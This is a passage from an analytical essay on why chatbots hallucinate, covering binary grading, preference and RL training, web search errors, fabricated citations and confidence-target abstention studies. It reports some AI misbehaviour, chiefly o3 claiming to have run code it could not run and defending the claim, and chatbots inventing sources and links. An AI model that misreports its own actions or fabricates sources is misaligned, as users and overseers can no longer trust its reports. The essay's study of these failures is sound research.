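| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

*Results without and with the consistency check, calculated from the published scores, which are rounded to two decimal places.*

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third of Claude's. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. If graders deducted a point for each wrong answer, the check would improve every model's score.

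Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", in which each question states how the grader will treat errors and abstentions. Their 2025 paper had already suggested stating a confidence threshold in the question, and the new paper tests the idea. When the question stated that an error would lose as many points as a correct answer earned, the models' net scores rose even without the check, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4 and from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5. But stating the rules did not make the models careful enough. When the stated penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

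They also report that with open rubrics the check helps at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because it comes from a different procedure, in which the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining when they disagreed. Comparing answers can evidently raise accuracy, even though abstaining can't under any form of binary grading.

### Raters who prefer confident answers

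Many developers also train chatbots on people's preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual version, if the reward model scores answers A and B as r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)). The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers.

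Suppose raters can't check a stranger's birthday, and prefer a specific date to "I don't know" 60% of the time. A reward model trained on those preferences will score the date higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, whether or not it is right. Mohsin and colleagues warn that if a reward model scores length and confidence above accuracy, it will push a chatbot towards detailed fabrications. *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 paper by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, offers some evidence for that condition. It examined collections of human preferences used in post-training and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty.

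Preference training can also reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which it made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. These findings are compatible because a rater may well recognize a famous misconception but is unlikely to spot a wrong date in a stranger's biography. Preference training may therefore work best on widely known errors and worst on the obscure facts that base models are most likely to get wrong.

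### Loss of calibration

The best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration is a chart in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.7 percentage points before reinforcement learning to 7.4 points afterwards. The report doesn't show which part of the training caused the change.

This differs from the miscalibration, δ, in the theorem about base models. δ also rises when a model learns to replace guesses with "I don't know", so Kalai and colleagues expect a chatbot that doesn't hallucinate to be poorly calibrated in that sense. The change in GPT-4 is more worrying, because a model is less able to decide which answers to withhold when its confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy.

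Newer evidence suggests that the effect depends on the training method and on when we measure confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned from a stronger model's correct solutions. Another learned by reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. The third learned by on-policy distillation, in which the stronger model gives feedback on each token of the copy's own attempts. The researchers measured confidence by how strongly the model's probabilities were concentrated on a few possible next tokens.

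The original model's confidence before it began reasoning distinguished problems it would solve from problems it wouldn't with an average AUROC of 0.594, where 0.5 is chance. After reinforcement learning, the AUROC was 0.320, so the model tended to be more confident about the problems it went on to fail. On-policy distillation raised it to 0.644.

Of the three models, the reinforcement-learning model had the confidence at the end of its reasoning that was most useful for picking out correct answers. Li and colleagues had each model attempt every problem many times, kept the 10% of attempts with the highest confidence, and took the most common answer among them. Compared with taking the most common answer among all the attempts, this raised the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% but lowered the accuracy of the other two by about five percentage points.

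If the same pattern holds for factual questions, a reasoning model trained this way should decide whether to abstain after its reasoning rather than before it. But Li and colleagues tested only mathematics, on one small model, without preference training. The score of 0.320 may also partly reflect the model's writing style, because they measured confidence before reasoning at a single token. A model that opens almost every solution with the same words will look confident at that token however hard the problem is.

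### Learning false facts in post-training

Post-training can also increase hallucination by teaching a model facts that it didn't learn in pretraining. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested this in 2024 by fine-tuning one of Google's models on questions and answers, varying how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts slowly, and once it had learned them, it made more errors on questions about things it had known before. Kalai and colleagues summarize the pattern as an initial fall in hallucination followed by a rise. Stopping the training early avoided much of the harm. One plausible explanation is that training on new facts teaches a model to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support.

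Reasoning models can learn false claims from their own output. Developers often reward only the final answer, so training reinforces everything the model wrote before a correct answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself, and then correctly answers "Mount Everest". The reward makes the whole text more likely, including the false claim about Arizona.

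Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on questions about either trivia or a set of stories. They collected false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers, and made each one an option in a four-choice question. They compared how often the models chose the false statement before and after the training step that rewarded it.

On average, the models chose the rewarded falsehoods 4.83 percentage points more often afterwards. For falsehoods they had produced on questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.17 points. It made almost no difference whether the model had retracted the false statement in its reasoning. The models also became less likely to abstain on questions about the rewarded falsehoods, by 7.23% on average. The effect on memory was generally strongest for the hardest training questions.

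Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that choosing a falsehood from a list is easier than producing it in an ordinary answer, but they found that the models also gave the rewarded statements a higher probability as free text. An increase of five points is modest for any one fact, but the models had a great many false statements to memorize. According to the model they used as a checker, between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false statement. Larger commercial models may write fewer of them. This problem would remain even if every benchmark gave credit for abstaining, because it comes from rewarding an answer without checking the reasoning.

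### Reasoning models and invented actions

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new reasoning models hallucinated more than their predecessor, o1, on PersonQA, the company's private set of questions about people. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced the accuracy and hallucination rates from OpenAI's safety document. The other columns below are calculated from those rates, assuming both are shares of all the questions.

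| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The accuracy and hallucination rates in OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* are probably shares of all questions. The card describes accuracy as a share of attempted answers, but then the two rates for each model should add up to 100%, and they don't.

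OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models have less knowledge of the world. It explained o3's result by saying that the model "tends to make more claims overall", both right and wrong. The table is consistent with this, since o3 answered 29 percentage points more of the questions than o1, 12 points more correctly and 17 points more incorrectly. o3 is clearly better than o1 under binary grading, but scores 26 to o1's 31 if each error loses a point.

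But OpenAI doesn't establish why o3 makes more claims, and it reports that the effect was minor on SimpleQA. Willison doubted that the result deserved the dozens of headlines it received, partly because OpenAI had shared so little about the test.

o3 also invented actions. In April 2025, the research organization Transluce reported on its tests of a pre-release version, which had no way to run code during the tests. o3 often claimed to have run code anyway, and defended the claim when challenged. In one conversation, it said it had done a calculation on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the result into its answer.

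Transluce suggested several explanations for o3's invented accounts of how it reached its answers. Training that rewards correct final answers gives a model no reason to admit that it couldn't carry out a task. A model that learned to solve problems with code tools may also still describe using them when it has none. Finally, OpenAI removed a model's earlier reasoning from the conversation before the next message, so o3 had no record of how it had reached an answer when a user asked. The missing record makes an invented account more likely, but doesn't explain why o3 gave one instead of admitting that it couldn't tell. These explanations are plausible, but Transluce offered them as hypotheses and didn't test them by training a model differently.

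Reasoning models don't have to guess this much. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer half of the questions in SimpleQA, a few months after o4-mini had declined almost none. The four models in the Nature study, all reasoning models, abstained between 1% and 33% of the time without the check. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. The Anthropic card reports a net score, so at least one major developer now publishes a result that penalizes guessing. Fewer factual errors don't necessarily mean fewer invented actions, which SimpleQA and PersonQA don't test.

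### Users and computing costs

Some critics think the incentives are mainly commercial. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that users would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. He added that measuring uncertainty takes much more computing, which would be too expensive for a free or cheap service with millions of users.

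The first argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Xing describes an air-quality monitoring project in Salt Lake City in which people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings. A pollution display is very different from a chatbot, and his figure of 30% for declined questions is probably too high for ordinary use. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions in SimpleQA, but it would decline far fewer everyday questions because they are much easier. Users may also leave a chatbot that gives them wrong answers, at least if they notice the errors. Companies could compare these effects by giving some users a more cautious version of a model than others, but Xing doesn't cite any such experiment.

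Cost may be a reason not to run every question several times, but it doesn't explain why a model would guess when it can abstain in a single call. The consistency check in the Nature study needs three calls to the model instead of one, which might roughly triple the cost of an answer. But GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions without this check, and the four larger models abstained more when the question included a penalty. Kalai and colleagues also argue that being calibrated takes much less computing than being accurate. Their example is a small model that knows no Māori and can easily decline a question in that language, while a model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident to be.

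### Whether benchmarks are the main cause

Kalai and colleagues call the abundance of badly designed evaluations the root problem, and hold that new hallucination tests will do little good while the main evaluations reward guessing. They are more careful in their post for OpenAI, where they concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Benchmarks can affect hallucination only if developers use the scores to help choose training data, methods or finished models. The Nature paper asserts that developers do this throughout development, but cites no evidence.

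Companies' own announcements are indirect evidence and suggest that they pay attention to benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI have both published results on several of the surveyed benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, when presenting their models. Google also highlighted SimpleQA accuracy when it launched Gemini 3, and Gemini 3 Pro abstained least of the models in the Nature study. There is better evidence that companies use right-or-wrong rewards in training. Atmakuru and Goyal describe their own training recipe, which rewards only the final response, as broadly consistent with what model providers have published.

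Developers choose their training rewards, however, and can penalize wrong answers in training regardless of how leaderboards score them. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, so a reward that scores no answer and a wrong answer the same doesn't follow the company's policy. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the 2025 paper. Their affiliation doesn't affect the arithmetic, but the paper places much of the responsibility on the whole field's tests and less on the choices of companies like OpenAI.

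Shared benchmarks could push every company towards guessing, but they can't explain why some models guess so much more than others. Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all face the same public benchmarks, yet Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer 1% of SimpleQA questions and Claude Opus 4.5 declined 33%. Binary grading on the main tests also didn't stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-5-thinking-mini, which scored slightly lower than o4-mini on accuracy.

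The GPT-5-mini experiment also shows that a developer doesn't always have to choose between a cautious chatbot and a high score. The model declined most questions by default but answered nearly all of them when told to guess. A company that runs its own tests could add that instruction for the tests and keep the more cautious behavior for its users. This wouldn't work on leaderboards where someone else fixes the prompt, and Kalai and colleagues would prefer to change the tests. But the option makes binary grading less of an obstacle than they suggest.

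The hallucination rate of Google's models on AA-Omniscience fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which is probably too large a drop to come from a routine version upgrade. If Google made its models more cautious because AA-Omniscience penalizes errors, that would support the view that incentives matter, but it would also mean that a single new benchmark can have a large effect. If Google had other reasons, benchmarks matter less than Kalai and colleagues believe. We can't determine Google's reasons from the scores alone.

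To test whether binary rewards encourage guessing, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same data, one with a binary reward and one with a penalty for errors, and compare how often they guess on unrelated factual questions. Measuring how much leaderboards influence the choice of reward would also require records of how companies decide what to train and release. Without this evidence, it is reasonable to believe that binary rewards encourage guessing, but the claim that public benchmarks are the main reason guessing persists remains a conjecture.

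## How web search changes the errors

Web search can supply facts that a model didn't learn in pretraining, so it should help most with rare facts and with facts newer than the training text. It can also cause new errors, since the chatbot may rely on the wrong page or misreport the right one.

### How much search helps

In March 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA's questions correctly from memory, while a version trained to use search answered 90% correctly. Some of the gain may come from the extra training. SimpleQA also suits search because its questions have short, settled answers that people can look up.

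OpenAI's August 2025 safety document for GPT-5 has a cleaner comparison because the company tested the same models with and without browsing. In one test, the models wrote short biographies. About 24% of the claims made by o3, OpenAI's older reasoning model, were false without browsing, and about 6% with it. For the reasoning version of GPT-5, the rate fell from just under 4% to about 1%. Browsing cut the rate of false claims by roughly three-quarters in both cases. But GPT-5 without browsing had a lower rate than o3 with it, so a better model can help as much as web access.

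OpenAI ran these tests on its own products and used a language model to check the results. The tests also concern facts that rarely change, where one good page is usually enough, so they are easier than questions about news.

### From the question to the pages

In 2025, people asked broadcasters, "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" The earthquake struck on 28 March that year, and the official count rose from 144 on the first day to more than 3,000 within a week. If a model's training text ended in 2024, it contains none of this, so without search the model should decline to answer.

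Most chatbots don't search the web for every question, because searching costs money and slows the reply. Routing software or the model itself chooses whether to search, based on the wording and context of the question. If the chatbot answers from its training data when it should have searched, a user who asks about a recent earthquake in Myanmar may get the death toll of an earlier one.

This kind of failure became news in January 2026, when American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. A few hours later, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture, and the chatbot replied that it hadn't happened. Two days after the raid, the Tow Center, a journalism research center at Columbia University, asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The center's CJR article, *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), argues that OpenAI is unlikely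 to have retrained the model in two days, so the answers must have differed because ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches.

That is probably right, but two days later there was also far more coverage to find, and OpenAI could have adjusted its routing in the meantime. Asking the same question many times on the same day would be a better test. Perplexity's chatbot, which is built around search, also denied the capture. A company spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud, which can lead it to use less computing power on the answer.

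If the chatbot does search, the model writes a query. The question about Myanmar doesn't mention a year, so an imprecise query could bring up the wrong earthquake or the first day's count. ChatEurope, a news project run by European media companies, has a chatbot that searches only its partners' articles. In a review of its first 16 months, ChatEurope (2026) reports that the chatbot does best with questions that name a topic, a place and a period. With vaguer questions, it is more likely to find articles from a period the user didn't have in mind.

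The system then has to choose among the pages it finds. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of 12,600 answers from six chatbots, describes a question about India's share of the world's merchant mariners, drawn from a BBC Hindi article. The article gave the share as 7%, but one chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. The auditors counted this as an error. They found milder forms of the same problem in most regions where the news wasn't in English. The example shows how an answer can depend on the language of the pages a chatbot relies on, though it doesn't establish which figure is true.

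Publishers also affect which sources chatbots cite, because many block the programs that AI companies use to collect pages. In the Stanford audit, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, reports on a study by the British think tank IPPR of more than 2,500 links. On average, 34% of each tool's links to news outlets went to a single outlet. A mistake by one newsroom can therefore reach a large share of a chatbot's users, though a narrow choice isn't an error in itself and the top outlets, the BBC and the Guardian, are well established.

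A page can also be deliberately false. Lawfare reported that, in 2024, leading models failed to identify the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post", which posed as local newspapers, as fronts for Russian propaganda. The risk is especially high soon after an event, when a false claim may be online before any correction. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that some chatbots gave corrected answers after it published its articles.

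### From the pages to the answer

Web pages are long, so the software often gives the model only the passages that seem to match the query, and these can lack context from the rest of the page. For example, a sentence that gives the death toll as 1,644 may have been correct on the morning it appeared, but the software might have left out the part of the page with the date. The model may then receive three passages with three different counts and no clear sign of which is the latest.

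A model with web search may still answer from what it learned in training instead of from the pages it is given. ChatEurope's team says it was harder to get the model to rely on the supplied articles than to connect the articles to the system. The team started with the fastest model available, but its answers left out details from the articles, so they switched to a slower, more capable one. They report a clear improvement but give no error rates.

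The largest study of chatbots' final answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC and published in October 2025. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put a shared set of 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Grok wasn't included. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether they wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster.

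Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant issue. The question about Myanmar was among the worst. Excluding sourcing issues, 47% of the answers to it had a significant issue, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Both answers are numbers, but only the Myanmar figure had been changing.

The 45% isn't a hallucination rate, because an answer could be counted for lacking context or links even if every statement in it was true. The share of answers with accuracy problems, including outdated information, was 20%, which is closer to what most people mean by hallucination. The raters worked for the organizations whose reporting the chatbots were using. Broadcasters have an interest in showing that chatbots handle their work badly, although this doesn't make any particular error less real.

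| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

*Free versions, May and June 2025, from the EBU and BBC study.*

Gemini raised the average a good deal, and without it about 34% of the answers would have had a significant issue. The BBC had run a smaller study a few months earlier, and on the BBC's own questions the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The EBU doesn't seem to have repeated the full study since. It was still using the 2025 figures in a public statement in July 2026, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported. The results are more than a year old, and the companies have since replaced the models tested.

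In *Hallucination-Free?*, published in a law journal in 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues tested whether most of these errors disappear when a chatbot searches only reliable documents. They studied legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which answer lawyers' questions by retrieving cases, statutes and commentary from the companies' own databases. In 2024 the researchers gave the tools about 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that didn't support it.

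LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 17% of the questions. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33%, and GPT-4, without retrieval, on 43%. These results are good evidence that chatbots still make many errors when they retrieve from a well-maintained database. They don't show exactly how much retrieval helps, because the systems also differed in other ways.

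Two of the errors help explain why. In both cases, the tool's library contained the right answer. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law. The test comes from a real case that belongs in any legal library, but the Supreme Court overruled that case and abandoned the test in 2022. A retrieval system that looks for text similar to the question won't necessarily rank the 2022 decision first. The researchers also asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the decision that legalized same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority, but the tool answered as if she had dissented and added more false information.

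Curated documents can still help a lot, as a study described in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found for political claims. ChatEurope found that its chatbot works well as long as its articles contain the answer, but many users ask for advice about their own situation, which news articles can't give.

### Invented links and mismatched ones

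The typical citation error depends on how the chatbot adds its links. In some systems, the software keeps the address of every page it fetched and adds the address to the answer. These links should work, but the page may not support the sentence next to it. In other systems, the model writes the address itself, as it writes any other text. Web addresses follow patterns and often contain the outlet's name, a date and a few words from the headline, so a model can produce a convincing address for a page that never existed.

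The Tow Center tested citations by eight AI search tools in February 2025, and CJR published the results in March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied a passage from each article, choosing passages for which a Google search returned the original in the first three results. They gave each passage to all eight tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

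The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity's free version did best, with 37% of its answers wrong, and Grok 3, then in beta, did worst, with 94%. DeepSeek credited the passage to the wrong source in 115 of its 200 answers. Half of the publishers allowed Google to collect their pages for Gemini, but it gave only one completely correct answer.

The researchers marked an answer correct only if the article, the publisher and the web address were all right, so Grok 3's 94% error rate probably includes many answers that named the right article but gave a bad link. Of its 200 answers, 154 contained a link that led to an error page, and the researchers note that it often invented the address even when it had identified the article. Bad links are still a serious fault in a tool that people use to find sources, but Grok 3 probably misidentified the article in fewer than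 94% of its answers.

The test is a fair measure of how well chatbots did a simple task that ordinary search engines could do. But the Tow Center ran each query only once, and few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation. The results are weak evidence of how often the same tools gave false answers to everyday questions, and all the models tested are now obsolete.

Both kinds of faulty citation appear in the EBU and BBC study, where sourcing was the most common problem and affected 31% of the answers. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all produced believable links to pages that didn't exist, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had deleted articles on controversial subjects. Mismatched links were common too. When asked about Viktor Orbán, Perplexity attributed a description of his rule to a German news program's page that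 didn't contain it. When answering the question about Myanmar, it gave NRK 19 links but referred to only three of them.

Gemini's main problem was that 54% of its answers made claims about their sources that were wrong or impossible to check, such as attributing a statement to a broadcaster but linking to someone else or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. The EBU suggests that asking Gemini to use a particular broadcaster's reporting may have caused the problem, because it could satisfy the request by naming the broadcaster. If so, Gemini would have done better with questions phrased the way most people ask them.

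A chatbot can also invent both an event and the link it cites for it. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots still struggle with news accuracy, study finds*, Gemini reported a strike by school bus drivers in Québec in September 2025 and cited examplefictif.ca, a news site that doesn't exist. The buses had stopped running because of a technical fault.

Newer models still invent links, judging by a test that the American group Just Facts published in August 2026. Its president, James Agresti, describes the test in *Artificial Ignorance* (Issues & Insights, 2026). The group gave 100 multiple-choice questions about American public policy to the paid versions of four chatbots, running GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7. It chose questions that tend to draw out false beliefs from the political left or right, and asked for the web address of each source. It wrote down its method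 in advance and used new accounts so that earlier conversations couldn't affect the answers.

The chatbots answered 326 of the 400 questions correctly, or about 82%, but fewer than half of their 419 links held up.

| Just Facts' verdict on the link | Links | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exists and supports the answer | 192 | 46% |
| Page doesn't exist | 104 | 25% |
| Page doesn't answer the question | 77 | 18% |
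| Page is unrelated to the subject | 18 | 4% |
| Page states the opposite of the answer | 15 | 4% |
| Page is false | 13 | 3% |

*The number of valid links is calculated from the other rows.*

ChatGPT had the highest share of valid links, at 57%, followed by Gemini at 49%, Claude at 44% and Grok at 32%. The sample was only about 100 links per chatbot, so the gap between Claude and Grok could be due to chance, but the gap between ChatGPT and Grok is too large for that.

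Just Facts has political commitments. Media Bias Fact Check places the group right of center and rates its factual reporting as mixed, mainly because the group selects evidence that favors conservative positions. AllSides rates it as centrist, but with low confidence. The group's politics could affect which answers it considers correct and which pages it considers false, but they matter much less when checking whether a page exists. The most reliable finding is therefore that 104 pages were missing, 86 of which left no trace in Google or the Internet Archive.

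The test may be a poor guide to ordinary searches. Agresti doesn't say whether the chatbots searched the web, but they must have made up most of those 86 addresses, because a search can't return a page that never existed. Just Facts also uploaded all 100 questions in one spreadsheet, which may have led the chatbots to fill in links from memory instead of looking up each one. Gemini couldn't read the file, and it invented questions and answered those before reporting the problem. The test shows that chatbots in 2026 still supply invented links when someone asks for sources, but it can't show how often they do so after a real search.

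Faulty links would do less harm if readers opened them. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 4% of respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% covers all respondents, and only about 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news each week, so the share among users may be much higher. Even so, an unopened link can make an answer look better supported than it is. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such links "ceremonial citations" in its contribution to the EBU study.

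### When the pages don't settle the question

After a search, the model still has to choose between answering and abstaining, and grading answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing. If pages about Myanmar give two different counts, a model trained this way will learn to pick one, even though a careful journalist would report both with their dates.

Search reduces the number of questions on which a model has to choose between guessing and abstaining. Suppose a model that never abstains knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on the other 60. If it finds 50 more answers with search, its wrong answers fall from 60 to 10, which is much better for users. But its hallucination rate as AA-Omniscience defines it, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, stays at 100% because it still guesses whenever it doesn't have the answer.

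The tools in the Tow Center's test behaved in much this way. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers, and never declined. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles than the free versions but gave more wrong answers, mainly because they declined less often. Copilot was the exception, declining more queries than it answered. It was the only tool with a publicly known crawler that none of the 20 publishers had blocked, so a lack of access can't easily explain why it declined so often. Its developer, Microsoft, may have set it up to decline more readily.

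In the EBU and BBC study, the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's earlier round. When a search finds nothing, an assistant may answer anyway, as Perplexity did when the Georgian public broadcaster asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute and told it to use the broadcaster's own site. Perplexity found no coverage there, but instead of reporting only that, it concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made the salute.

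NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found a similar change in its regular tests of leading chatbots on false claims circulating in the news. In August 2024, the chatbots gave no substantive answer to 31% of its prompts and repeated the false claim in response to 18%. A year later, when more of them could search the web, they answered every prompt and repeated the false claim 35% of the time. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports NewsGuard's view that abandoning caution has had a real downside.

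The same figures also imply that the share of prompts the chatbots handled correctly rose from 51% to 65%. In net terms, of the 31 prompts in every hundred that they had previously declined, they now got 14 right and 17 wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. The figures also combine the effect of search with those of new models and looser rules about news, which arrived in the same year.

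More recent results are mixed. In January, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, but it used a different set of claims, so the fall from 35% may not be a real improvement. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots did surprisingly well. NPR also tested the AI summaries that appear above search results. Google showed one for all but three of the queries, while Microsoft's Bing showed one for fewer than half. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries with faulty summaries, Bing stopped showing summaries for them.

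When Bing shows no summary, the software around the model can be what withholds the answer, leaving the user with ordinary search results. That works for queries already known to cause problems. For new ones, the model has to detect that the retrieved pages don't contain the answer and then decline to give one. The models that Nguyen and colleagues studied often failed to do this with unanswerable questions.

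## Training models to say they do not know

A chatbot that declines questions needs a standard for when to do so. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the standard in the question itself, as a confidence target t. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is greater than t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above the target.

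### How a confidence target works

If a model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Abstaining always scores zero, so answering has a higher expected score only when the model's chance of being right, p, is greater than the target, t. When p is less than t, the expected score for answering is negative.

At a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. With an 80% chance it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2 points, a misprint that would put the break-even point at 67%. The Nature version has the correct figure.

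| Target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

In their experiments, Kalai and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for an error. This rule creates the same incentives as the original, because subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the original scores. They chose this version because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

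The right confidence target, t, depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for an elevator. If the question doesn't state the penalty for errors, a model that guesses often will do best when the penalty is low, and one that often abstains will do best when it is high. If the question states the penalty, one model can do best at every target, provided it can estimate its chance of being right and compare that with t.

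### Whether models follow a stated target

The four large models in the Nature study abstained more often as the target rose, but still not often enough at targets of 75% and 90%. Claude Opus 4.5 also answered more questions when instructed never to abstain, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%.

Smaller models do much worse. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training. These 12 versions answered 1,000 short factual questions, half from the trivia collection TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. Moon used Kalai and colleagues' wording of the rule. On 500 of the questions, he also tried adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

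| Stated target | Abstained, without the extra line | Abstained, with the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

*Averages for the 12 model versions in Moon's study.*

The extra line had a very large effect, while changing the target had almost none. Without the line, the models even abstained 5.5 percentage points less at a 90% target than at 50%. The 91% abstention rate alone doesn't show that the models were responding to the penalty, because more than half of that abstention also appears when there is no penalty.

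A model that abstains from a question at a target of 50% should also abstain at 90%, unless its confidence has changed. Moon found that the models broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and the worst model broke it on 40%. Without the extra line, all 12 models scored worse at a target of 75% than they would have by declining every question.

These results could mean that the models estimated their own accuracy poorly, so Moon also showed each model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the target. A model told that an answer has a 70% chance of being right should give it when the target is 50% and withhold it when the target is 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the target, the models averaged 0.037. They did somewhat better, at 0.182, when the prompt gave the numbers without a question or answer.

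The abstention rate was already 93% at the lowest target, so it had little room to rise. But Moon also tested eight other open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and some abstained far less. Phi-4, for example, abstained on 38% of the questions at a target of 50% and 41% at 90%. Two of the eight, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, responded clearly to the target when Moon gave them the probability, but hardly changed their decisions about their own answers. The study is good evidence that small models don't follow stated targets, but it doesn't cover the largest commercial models, whose abstention rates did move in the right direction in the Nature study.

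In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a longer prompt to try to improve a model's decisions about whether to answer. They asked the model for a confidence score along with its answer, gave it five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence, and told it that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention earns 0.4. If p is the model's confidence in its answer, it should answer when p − (1 − p) is greater than 0.4, which means when p is above 70%.

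The main comparison tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Meta's Llama 3 8B on PopQA questions. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers then made it guess to check whether it had withheld a wrong answer or a right one.

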